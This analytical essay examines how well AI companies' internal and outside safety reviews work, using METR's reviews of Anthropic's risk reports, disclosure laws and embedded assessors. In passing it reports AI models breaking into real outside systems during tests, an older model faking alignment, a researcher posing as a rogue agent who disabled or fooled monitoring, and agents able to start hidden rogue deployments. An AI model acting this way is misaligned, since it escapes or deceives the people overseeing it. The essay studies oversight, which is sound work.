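Before this review, METR (2026) received five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version. It also had a draft of the internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. Its summary doesn't compare its objections with the internal team's, so it isn't clear how many were new to Anthropic.

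METR's May 2026 review was harsher. It covered one section of a broader Risk Report from February. In that section, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR didn't think the report adequately supported this conclusion.

Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey about how people used the model. METR objected that the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and the framing was poor. METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Its argument left out a middle case, in which AI speeds up AI research a great deal without fully automating it.

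METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. It agreed because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field.

Anthropic then revised the report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drops the objection to the miscounted answer but reaches the same verdict. Correcting one answer in a small survey doesn't make the survey much better evidence. METR recommends reading the original review, which covers the report as Anthropic first sent it.

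METR's summary doesn't indicate that this section was internally reviewed, so the miscount can't be blamed on the Stress-Testing Team. But whatever checks Anthropic made before publication missed the mistake, which anyone could have found by comparing the text with the survey results.

### The August 2026 report

In August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but it chose the higher rating because recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. Senior people at Anthropic had argued on both sides.

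The report includes an unusual internal review. Anthropic gave its model Claude Mythos 5 access to internal documents, Slack channels and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented or left out anything the company knew. The model took 24 minutes and began its review by pointing out its conflict of interest. It called the draft candid and largely faithful, but described one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also wrote that a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and that Anthropic had removed an entire incident that was among the most informative about the model's alignment.

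Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail if it had had more time, but it published the report anyway. A review that finishes too late for anyone to act on it is close to a formality inside the company, but this one was still useful to readers because Anthropic published the review.

METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) followed in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public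 also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

Both the company's own model and the outside reviewers had read unpublished material and found the public version more reassuring than that material justified.

The reviews differed more in their reasons for the "low" rating than in the rating itself. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) builds its case on eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm unnoticed. Others are that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely and that the company's safeguards would probably limit the harm. These claims depend on one another, so they don't amount to eight separate layers of protection. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, points out that Anthropic concedes many of the other claims would fail if the first were false.

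In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered the same subject as its harsh review in May, but METR had much more access this time. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

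The table compares the five published reviews.

| Review | Agreed on the level of risk? | Opinion of Anthropic's case | What helped to support the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025, sabotage | Yes, very low | Mostly adequate, with three significant issues | Opus 4's limited capabilities and experience with earlier models |
| March 2026, sabotage | Yes, very low but not negligible | Several weak supporting claims | Weeks of public use without major incidents |
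| May 2026, automated research | Yes, very low | Inadequate | Outside tests and no public reports of automation |
| October 2026, misalignment | Yes, low, as a best guess | "Far from adequate" for ruling out misalignment | Limited capabilities |
| November 2026, automated research | Yes, low | Early warning threshold plausibly crossed | Extensive unpublished data |

All five outside reviews agreed with Anthropic's conclusions. That record is compatible with consistently good internal work, but a count of agreements leaves out that in May and October METR accepted the conclusion while rejecting much of the argument for it.

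Limited capabilities are also only a temporary reason for METR to agree with Anthropic. In 2025, METR could say that even a model that reliably completed hour-long software tasks would fall far short of what serious sabotage requires. A year later, it could no longer rule out that Anthropic's models had crossed a warning threshold for automating research. If the models keep improving and the evidence about their alignment doesn't, METR could stop agreeing even if Anthropic's arguments are no worse than before.

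### How much METR's agreement adds

METR's judgment was not independent of the internal team's. The first review began on August 20, 2025, and METR received a draft of the internal review shortly afterward, while still working on its own. Both groups commented on the same drafts while Anthropic revised them, so by October each had influenced the document it was judging.

This makes it harder to estimate how many faults both groups missed. Suppose the internal team lists ten faults, METR lists 12, and six are on both lists. If they had worked separately, METR would seem to catch 60% of faults, because it found six of the internal team's ten. Its 12 would then be 60% of about 20 faults. The two lists cover 16, so about four would remain unseen. But suppose METR found three of the six shared faults only because it had read the internal draft. Without the draft, it would have listed nine faults,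 three of them shared. Its catch rate would then be 30%, and the total would be about 30 faults. The two lists would still cover 16, so about 14 would remain unseen.

METR also relied on Anthropic for estimates of how much more computing power had gone into the company's newer models, and couldn't verify them. It asked to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers to METR's checklist, a good way to catch misleading answers, but had managed only one interview by the time it published. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the company's.

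METR had more evidence of its own about the models' capabilities. It had measured how long a task Anthropic's models could complete, and Anthropic let it talk to Apollo Research, another outside tester, about an early version of Opus 4. In the first round, METR agreed fully with the claim about capabilities but had doubts about the two claims that depended more on Anthropic's own tests and training records. METR's agreement therefore adds more evidence about what the models can do than about whether they are aligned or whether the company's monitoring works.

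Some critics doubt that METR can check Anthropic at all. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of those employees. Gyges writes that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

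These ties are a reason to give METR's five agreements less weight, because a friendly reviewer would also have agreed all five times. They are less of a reason to doubt METR's criticisms, because a reviewer who wanted to please Anthropic would have been unlikely to write that the company's report didn't support its conclusion.

A more serious problem is that Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the October 2026 review. Jurkovic and colleagues report that Anthropic removed nothing and that they didn't change any of their conclusions. But outsiders can't tell from published reviews alone whether a company has ever vetoed one.

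METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but in November Anthropic used its right to redact and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. That concern is legitimate, since publishing a method for faster AI research could itself be dangerous. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgment on points where another expert might have disagreed.

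In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), published a few weeks earlier, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, had argued against this kind of trust. She wrote that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, partly so that outsiders can tell which evaluators are competent. The 2025 review was better by that standard because it gave METR's objections in detail, and METR thought that Anthropic's redactions were justified and mostly didn't affect its disagreements.

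### Problems that weren't in the reports

Both groups started from Anthropic's account of its own systems, which left out any problem the company hadn't noticed. The Next Web, quoting Anthropic's August 2026 report, describes one such problem. Anthropic uses filters to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, these filters didn't run on the platforms where contractors talk to the models and give feedback. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off the blocking. It had also switched off the logging, so no reviewer received the conversations that the filters should have flagged.

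Anthropic published its February 2026 report while the filters were still off. It later wrote that the report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". According to The Next Web, Anthropic has since raised its estimate of the risk its models posed in February from "very low" to "low".

Anthropic then had another Claude model search everything people had typed during those months. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from attempts to test the models. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 of the test conversations, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company thinks the gap is very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, but it concluded that there was an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us", which seems right.

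In those 1,135 conversations, staff and testers sent the models dangerous biological questions through the platforms where the filters were off, apparently without anyone realizing that contractors had no filters either. Some of the staff and testers may have expected the filters to be off for their own work. A test can reveal a missing safeguard only if someone knows that the safeguard should have responded and checks whether it did.

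This gap was outside the scope of METR's reviews, so it would be unfair to say METR missed it. Anthropic's February report covered several kinds of catastrophic risk, but METR's May review covered only the section on automated research, and its two earlier reviews were about sabotage. An outsider who heard that METR had reviewed the February report could easily have assumed METR had checked the biological safeguards too.

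A second case is closer to a blind spot shared by internal and outside reviewers. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four times when Claude models got into other organizations' real systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had connected them to the internet. One incident, in January 2026, involved an early version of Opus 4.6, the model that both the internal team and METR were reviewing a few weeks later.

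Neither group could have taken the incident into account, because Anthropic didn't discover it until August. The incident happened in a test, so it doesn't contradict METR's statement in March that there had been no major incidents in public use. But it weakens the inference from "no known incidents" to "no incidents", because nobody had yet searched the records thoroughly.

The way Anthropic found the incident favors outside review. The company had already searched about 141,000 test transcripts and disclosed three incidents in July, but that search missed a set of transcripts. Staff found them only while gathering material to send to METR, before METR had read any of them. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

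The blog essay on Anthropic's report describes another hidden failure. An older Claude model had pretended to be aligned in some conversations. Filters were supposed to keep these conversations out of later models' training data, but they let copies through for several generations. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* attributes this partly to teams' conflicting ideas about who was responsible for the filtering. Engineers came across the problem while investigating odd behavior in a new model. Another committee reading the written safety argument would probably not have found it.

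### What one open company can show

Anthropic's reports show that internal review by capable people is not always enough to make a safety argument sound. The company has a team dedicated to finding weaknesses, publishes the names of some of its reviewers and lets outsiders criticize the result. Its arguments still contained a miscounted survey answer, a wrong statement about training and conclusions that the evidence didn't support.

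Five METR reviews of Anthropic's arguments can't show how often this happens elsewhere. Companies that publish less may have worse reviews and prefer to keep them private, or they may review products just as well and dislike publicity. An outsider can't tell from the METR reviews which is true of Google or OpenAI.

Other companies have also given METR some access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Because this was one outside assessment of four companies, readers can't use it to compare an internal review with an outside review of the same argument. Cotra thinks the companies' public claims about losing control of AI are generally too vague to confirm or refute, and that no company's claims cover all the important questions.

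Openness can also make a company look worse than its competitors. The Next Web found no rival that had published anything comparable about its own safeguards, so a careless reader might conclude that only Anthropic had such problems. Suppose half of all AI companies have a gap like the one on the contractor platforms, and an open company would find and disclose it 80% of the time. If the open company reports no gap, the chance that it has one falls from 50% to 17%, while the chance stays at 50% for a company that never discloses such gaps.

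## What to ask a company for in place of a count

To judge what an approval is worth, an outsider needs to know what the reviewers decided, what they saw and what they missed. Six questions get at this:

1. How many releases needed a review last year, and how many went out without one?
2. How many did the reviewers refuse, delay or approve only after changes, and how often did managers overrule them?
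3. What evidence did each review use that the earlier reviews of the same release didn't have?
4. What objections did reviewers put in writing, and how did the company answer them?
5. When someone planted known faults in the review files, how many did the reviewers catch?
6. Which serious incidents involved approved products, and what had the reviewers written about that danger?

The order of the questions matters a little because the first answer gives the total needed to interpret the others. A company can answer the first four from records it should already keep. Answering the last two requires a new test for the fifth and a search of the company's logs for the sixth.

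A regulator may be able to compel answers, and a large customer can write the questions into a contract. If the company refuses to answer a journalist, the journalist can only report that it declined. A refusal to answer is weak evidence by itself of a poor review process, because a company's lawyers may advise it even when the process is good.

### Eligible releases and outcomes

Suppose a company answers that 2,600 releases needed a review and 2,500 got one. An outsider can then ask about the other 100, which a count of reviews would not have revealed. They may be harmless, or they may be launches that someone senior rushed.

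A company can game this answer most easily by defining "release" narrowly, such as by calling a new model an update or leaving out models that only its own staff use. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks may arise during internal use, long before the public sees a model. It adds that tests of a finished model couldn't have caught what led to the Hugging Face break-in. Apollo has an interest because it wants to do this kind of work inside AI companies, but its point about timing is right. The list should therefore include models that went into staff use and the largest training runs. A company can fairly withhold the names and launch dates of unannounced products, but totals for each level of risk don't reveal them.

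The second answer shows whether reviewers can change anything. Overruled refusals belong in it because the reviewers did their job and the release went ahead anyway. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a set of grades from a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group. It also says nobody outside Google DeepMind can tell which internal body could halt a deployment without the executives' agreement.

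A company can inflate its figures for required changes and refusals by counting corrected typing errors as changes, or by submitting a few hopeless proposals for the reviewers to turn down. An outsider can make this harder by asking the company to name the largest changes, since anyone can check whether the product on sale has, for example, a new approval step. Withdrawn proposals need a separate count, because otherwise a team that expects a refusal can withdraw the day before and keep the proposal out of the figures. The company may keep private what an abandoned product would have done, but it has no good reason to hide how many it abandoned.

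### New evidence and written dissent

The third question, which asks for one finding that only this review made, is the best guard against a long list of committees. To look thorough, a company can attach a thick folder of documents to every review, whether or not anyone reads them. For some reviews the answer will be "none", which is fine if the review exists to check a contract or a license. The exact test questions should stay private, because a developer could train a model to pass them, and so should working instructions for an attack. A company can still describe what it tested without revealing either, for example by saying "We tested two-hour conversations with users in distress".

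Records of dissent are harder to get. A written objection shows that at least one reviewer looked closely enough to disagree, and the company's reply shows whether anyone took it seriously. But reviewers who expect their notes to leak will raise their doubts by phone, and managers can ask them to soften a draft. The record is most useful if reviewers write their opinions before they hear anyone else's and can't edit them afterward.

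A written policy doesn't guarantee that people feel free to object. The Future of Life Institute rated Meta's whistleblowing policy as reasonable, but thought that Meta had undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. A company should withhold dissenters' names, mainly to protect them, but it can still publish the number of objections, a summary of the most serious one and how it responded to that one. If hundreds of reviews produced no objections, an outsider should ask how the company collects them.

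### How a planted-fault test sets a number

Only the fifth of the six questions measures the miss rate directly. Suppose someone writes 30 review files, each with a different serious fault, and mixes them in with the ordinary ones. The reviewers catch all 30. Their miss rate for such faults could still be above zero, since reviewers who miss 5% would catch all 30 in 21% of tests (0.95^30). Reviewers who miss 20% would do so in only about one test in 800.

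Statisticians usually draw the line at the miss rate, m, that would produce a perfect score only 5% of the time:

(1 − m)^30 = 0.05, so m = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) = 9.5%

If reviewers catch all 30 faults, the 95% upper bound on their miss rate is about 10%. Dividing three by the number of faults gives nearly the same answer. Catching ten out of ten would give a bound of 26%, and catching 100 out of 100 would give 3%. One miss among the 30 would raise the 10% bound to about 15%.

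By the updating rule, if the reviewers miss 10% of unsafe releases and approve every safe one, their approval lowers a 10% chance that a release is unsafe to 1.1%. The test should also include files without faults, because reviewers who object to everything would catch all 30 faults. Thirty extra files would add only about 1% to a workload of 2,500 cases.

The bound applies only to faults like the planted ones. Suppose that a third of a company's real faults show up only in long conversations, and that the reviewers miss 80% of those and none of the others. Their true miss rate is 27%. If the testers plant only faults that also show up in short conversations, the reviewers will find 30 out of 30, and the company can announce that their miss rate is at most 10%. A perfect score would be nearly impossible if the testers planted both kinds in realistic proportions.

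Past incidents, near misses and problems at other companies are good sources of realistic faults, once the details are changed so that nobody recognizes them. Some of the files should contain a false statement that reviewers could catch only by checking it, since all three ethics boards missed the forged license. The 30 faults should also differ from one another, because 30 versions of the same mistake test little more than one does.

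Planting a fault in a review file tests only whether reviewers notice it. To learn whether the company's tests would have found the fault so that it reached the file, someone has to plant it in a copy of the product or behave like a faulty product. A researcher from METR did something similar at Anthropic. By METR's account, the researcher played a misbehaving AI agent from inside the company and disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort, though the software would have caught the attempt almost immediately if it had also been watching the researcher's notes. This tested monitors rather than a review committee, but it shows that a company can let an outsider try such things without disaster.

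Companies can cheat by warning the reviewers that a test is coming, or by running several tests and publishing only the best result. Reviewers who miss 10% of faults have a 4% chance of a perfect score on one test with 30 faults, but a 35% chance of at least one perfect score over ten such tests. An outside tester can prevent most of this selective publication by announcing each test in advance and promising to publish the result. The company can keep the test files secret to reuse them. Publishing the score, the types of fault and the number of tests reveals nothing useful to competitors.

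### Incidents after approval

Incidents show which faults reached real products despite review. The reviewers' notes then help locate the failure. If the reviewers warned of the danger and managers released the product anyway, better reviewers wouldn't have helped. If the notes never mention the danger, the reviewers probably lacked evidence or imagination.

A company that doesn't search its records will have few incidents to report. Anthropic found a break-in by one of its models only months after it happened, while gathering transcripts to send to METR. An outsider should ask how the company searched its records and how much of them the search covered. A product with a hundred million users will also produce more incidents than one with a thousand, so the number of incidents is as hard to interpret as the number of reviews.

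The company should keep users' identities private, along with any security flaw it hasn't repaired. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix findings before publication. That is fair if the delay has an end date, because otherwise the company can withhold a finding indefinitely by not finishing the repair.

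### Twelve sign-offs or two tested reviews

Company A says that twelve committees signed off on its new product, and publishes nothing about their decisions. Company B's product passed two reviews. Company B's reviewers caught all 30 faults in a planted-fault test, and an outside assessor examines its products and publishes the findings. Which product is less likely to be unsafe? The answer depends on these assumptions:

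- At each company, 100 of every 1,000 candidate releases are unsafe, and the reviewers approve all 900 safe ones.
- Of the 100 unsafe releases, 30 have a fault that the company's own evidence doesn't show, so no internal reviewer can catch it.
- Each of A's committees would miss 40% of the visible faults if it worked alone, which is the middle of the range suggested by ethics committees. Dependence between the committees is high on the nuclear handbook's scale, and all twelve must approve.
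- B's two reviews together miss 10% of the visible faults, roughly the worst rate that fits the test result.
- The assessor finds half of the hidden faults, and B fixes those before release.

A's first committee misses 40% of the visible faults, and each later committee misses 70% of those that are left. After twelve committees, only 0.8% of the visible faults remain (0.4 × 0.7^11), which is less than one release. All 30 releases with hidden faults go out, so 3.3% of A's approved releases are unsafe. B releases seven with visible faults and 15 with hidden ones, so 2.4% of its approved releases are unsafe.

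B does slightly better than A because its assessor sees something that nobody inside the company saw. B's tested reviewers aren't the reason, since A's twelve committees catch more of the visible faults than B's two reviews do.

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3% | 2.4% |
| A's later committees simply repeat the first one's verdict | 6.1% | 2.4% |
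| A would release the product whatever its committees said | 10% | 2.4% |
| The assessor finds no hidden faults, or finds them only after release | 3.3% | 3.9% |
| The planted faults were too easy, and B really misses 30% of visible faults | 3.3% | 3.8% |
| Only 10 of the 100 unsafe releases have hidden faults | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| B's products are riskier, and 200 of its 1,000 candidates are unsafe | 3.3% | 5.2% |

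Any of the last four changes would make A's product the better choice. B would lose its lead if the assessor found fewer than about 22% of the hidden faults, if B's reviewers missed more than about 22% of the visible ones, or if more than 13% of B's candidate releases were unsafe to begin with.

All four of those reversals rely on the 3.3% estimate for A or one calculated just as generously, and A has given outsiders no reason to believe such estimates. Its committees may be as good as the first row assumes, or they may be copying one another, or management may ignore them. An outsider who gives these possibilities equal weight should estimate A's risk at about 6%, and B's risk is then lower under every change in the table. A could change that conclusion by answering the second and third questions. If its twelve committees refuse releases and look at different evidence, they might well be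 better than B's two.

### What the law makes companies disclose

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most capable models to publish a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively in-house. It must also explain how the company uses outside assessors and how its internal governance makes sure staff follow the framework. With each new model, the company must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and say how involved outside evaluators were. If it redacts any of this, it must describe and justify the redaction as far as it can, and keep the full text for five years.

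So California law gives outsiders a description of the process and part of an answer to the third question. A company can comply without revealing how many releases its reviewers refused or what share of faults they miss. It must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but those reports go to the state.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 goes further. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor with a full list of releases could verify the answers to the first two questions.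 An auditor who checks only that the company followed its own written procedure would repeat the practice Michael Power criticized in the 1990s.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but its safety chapter calls for more information on internal governance than California does. Companies that sign it agree to specify who oversees the most serious risks, who is responsible for managing them, who monitors them and who provides assurance that the controls work. They also report to the EU's AI Office on why they went ahead with a model and how they decided, including whether outsiders influenced the decision. The public sees at most a summary, so the code is more useful to the regulator than to a customer.

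### METR's report on four companies

In May 2026, METR published its *Frontier Risk Report*, which covers AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally between February 16 and March 16. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and answered questions about how it used and monitored them. Some also told METR privately about incidents.

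METR looked at whether the agents could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without people's knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but couldn't have kept a large one hidden from an active investigation. The companies' monitoring had caught many cases of harmful behavior, but its quality varied, and METR thought an agent could disable or fool some of it. METR assessed whole companies over a set period, so its assessment could cover a dangerous model that nobody planned to release, which a review tied to launches would automatically leave out.

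The companies had no right to approve the final report, but METR let any of them leave the project silently, for any reason, until they had approved the use of their private information, so readers can't tell whether another company started and dropped out. METR also admits that it needs good relations with the companies, which made it slower to challenge redactions. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. The report is therefore little help to a customer choosing between two of the four companies, although METR deserves credit for disclosing these terms.

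The findings also go out of date quickly. METR expected that more robust rogue deployments, ones harder to detect or shut down, would become substantially more plausible within months. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that July.

### Assessors inside Anthropic

In September 2026, the heads of several AI companies promised to let outside assessors work inside their companies with about the same access as employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) says the company had started doing this with a team from METR to narrow the gap between what outsiders and its own staff understand about its systems.

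Anthropic has given METR unusually generous terms. According to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customers' data, legally privileged material and the design of its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Any company that answers the six questions could adopt the same rule, which protects real secrets and discourages unjustified redactions.

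METR staff worked at Anthropic for just over eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, who held about fifteen interviews. METR accepted no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. The study took roughly 27 weeks of one person's time on a single question, far more than the one week per case that fifty full-time reviewers could give 2,500 cases.

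METR was free to reveal that Anthropic had redacted most of its key evidence, and it published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know what is missing.

Anthropic's other assessors are less clearly independent. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic. Anthropic itself said that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture is large enough to survive the loss of one client, which helps, but the people who run the Anthropic contract may not want to lose it.

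### Assessors inside OpenAI

OpenAI announced its own program on November 16. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Their work has barely begun, so outsiders can judge only the program's terms.

Apollo Research has the largest team with a published size. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working at OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training encourages models to subvert their developers' control, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests missed. That comes close to measuring a miss rate, but for tests and monitors rather than for a review committee.

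Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week study of OpenAI's alignment tests. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends and decides whether to give them more access than the two organizations agreed at the start. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused. It can't publish results about models that only OpenAI's staff use, but the board's Safety and Security Committee will receive the full findings, which will give it a source of information besides management's briefings.

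Goodfire's role is different because it studies the inner workings of models, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this looks a lot like contract work. An outsider counting OpenAI's assessors should probably count three.

The blogger also quotes Apollo's terms on interviews. Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. This rule protects OpenAI from gossip but gives the company some control over whether Apollo can publish its employees' dissent.

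Critics say the program falls short of what Sam Altman promised in September, and Transluce agrees that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded a safety research group, objects that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. She says talking to employees matters because they "tell you what you're missing". OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

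None of the four is studying how well OpenAI's committees review a release. OpenAI chose to begin with training and internal use, which is reasonable after the July break-in but leaves the first two questions unanswered. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, with detailed reports at least every quarter and clear ways to raise serious concerns. Pilots of six weeks or four months don't meet that standard. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the assessments "may not amount to much" if the findings have little influence on the companies' decisions, and this applies to Anthropic as well.

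### The AI Safety Index

Someone who needs to compare companies today can consult the Future of Life Institute's index. For the summer 2026 edition, seven outside experts read the evidence and graded nine companies on 37 indicators, including tests for dangerous abilities and protection for whistleblowers. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. On governance and accountability, the topic closest to internal review, Anthropic got a B, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−.

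The experts worked from public documents and a survey that only five of the nine companies answered. They had no access to internal reviews, so a company with good reviewers that disclosed little would score badly. Each expert also decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute keeps the individual grades confidential. Some indicators have little to do with how well a company reviews its products, such as whether it endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence or took part in the institute's own survey.

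The evidence ends on June 3, before the Hugging Face break-in and before either company gave its new assessors access. Microsoft isn't one of the nine companies graded, so a customer trying to interpret its nearly 2,500 reviews won't find a grade for the company.
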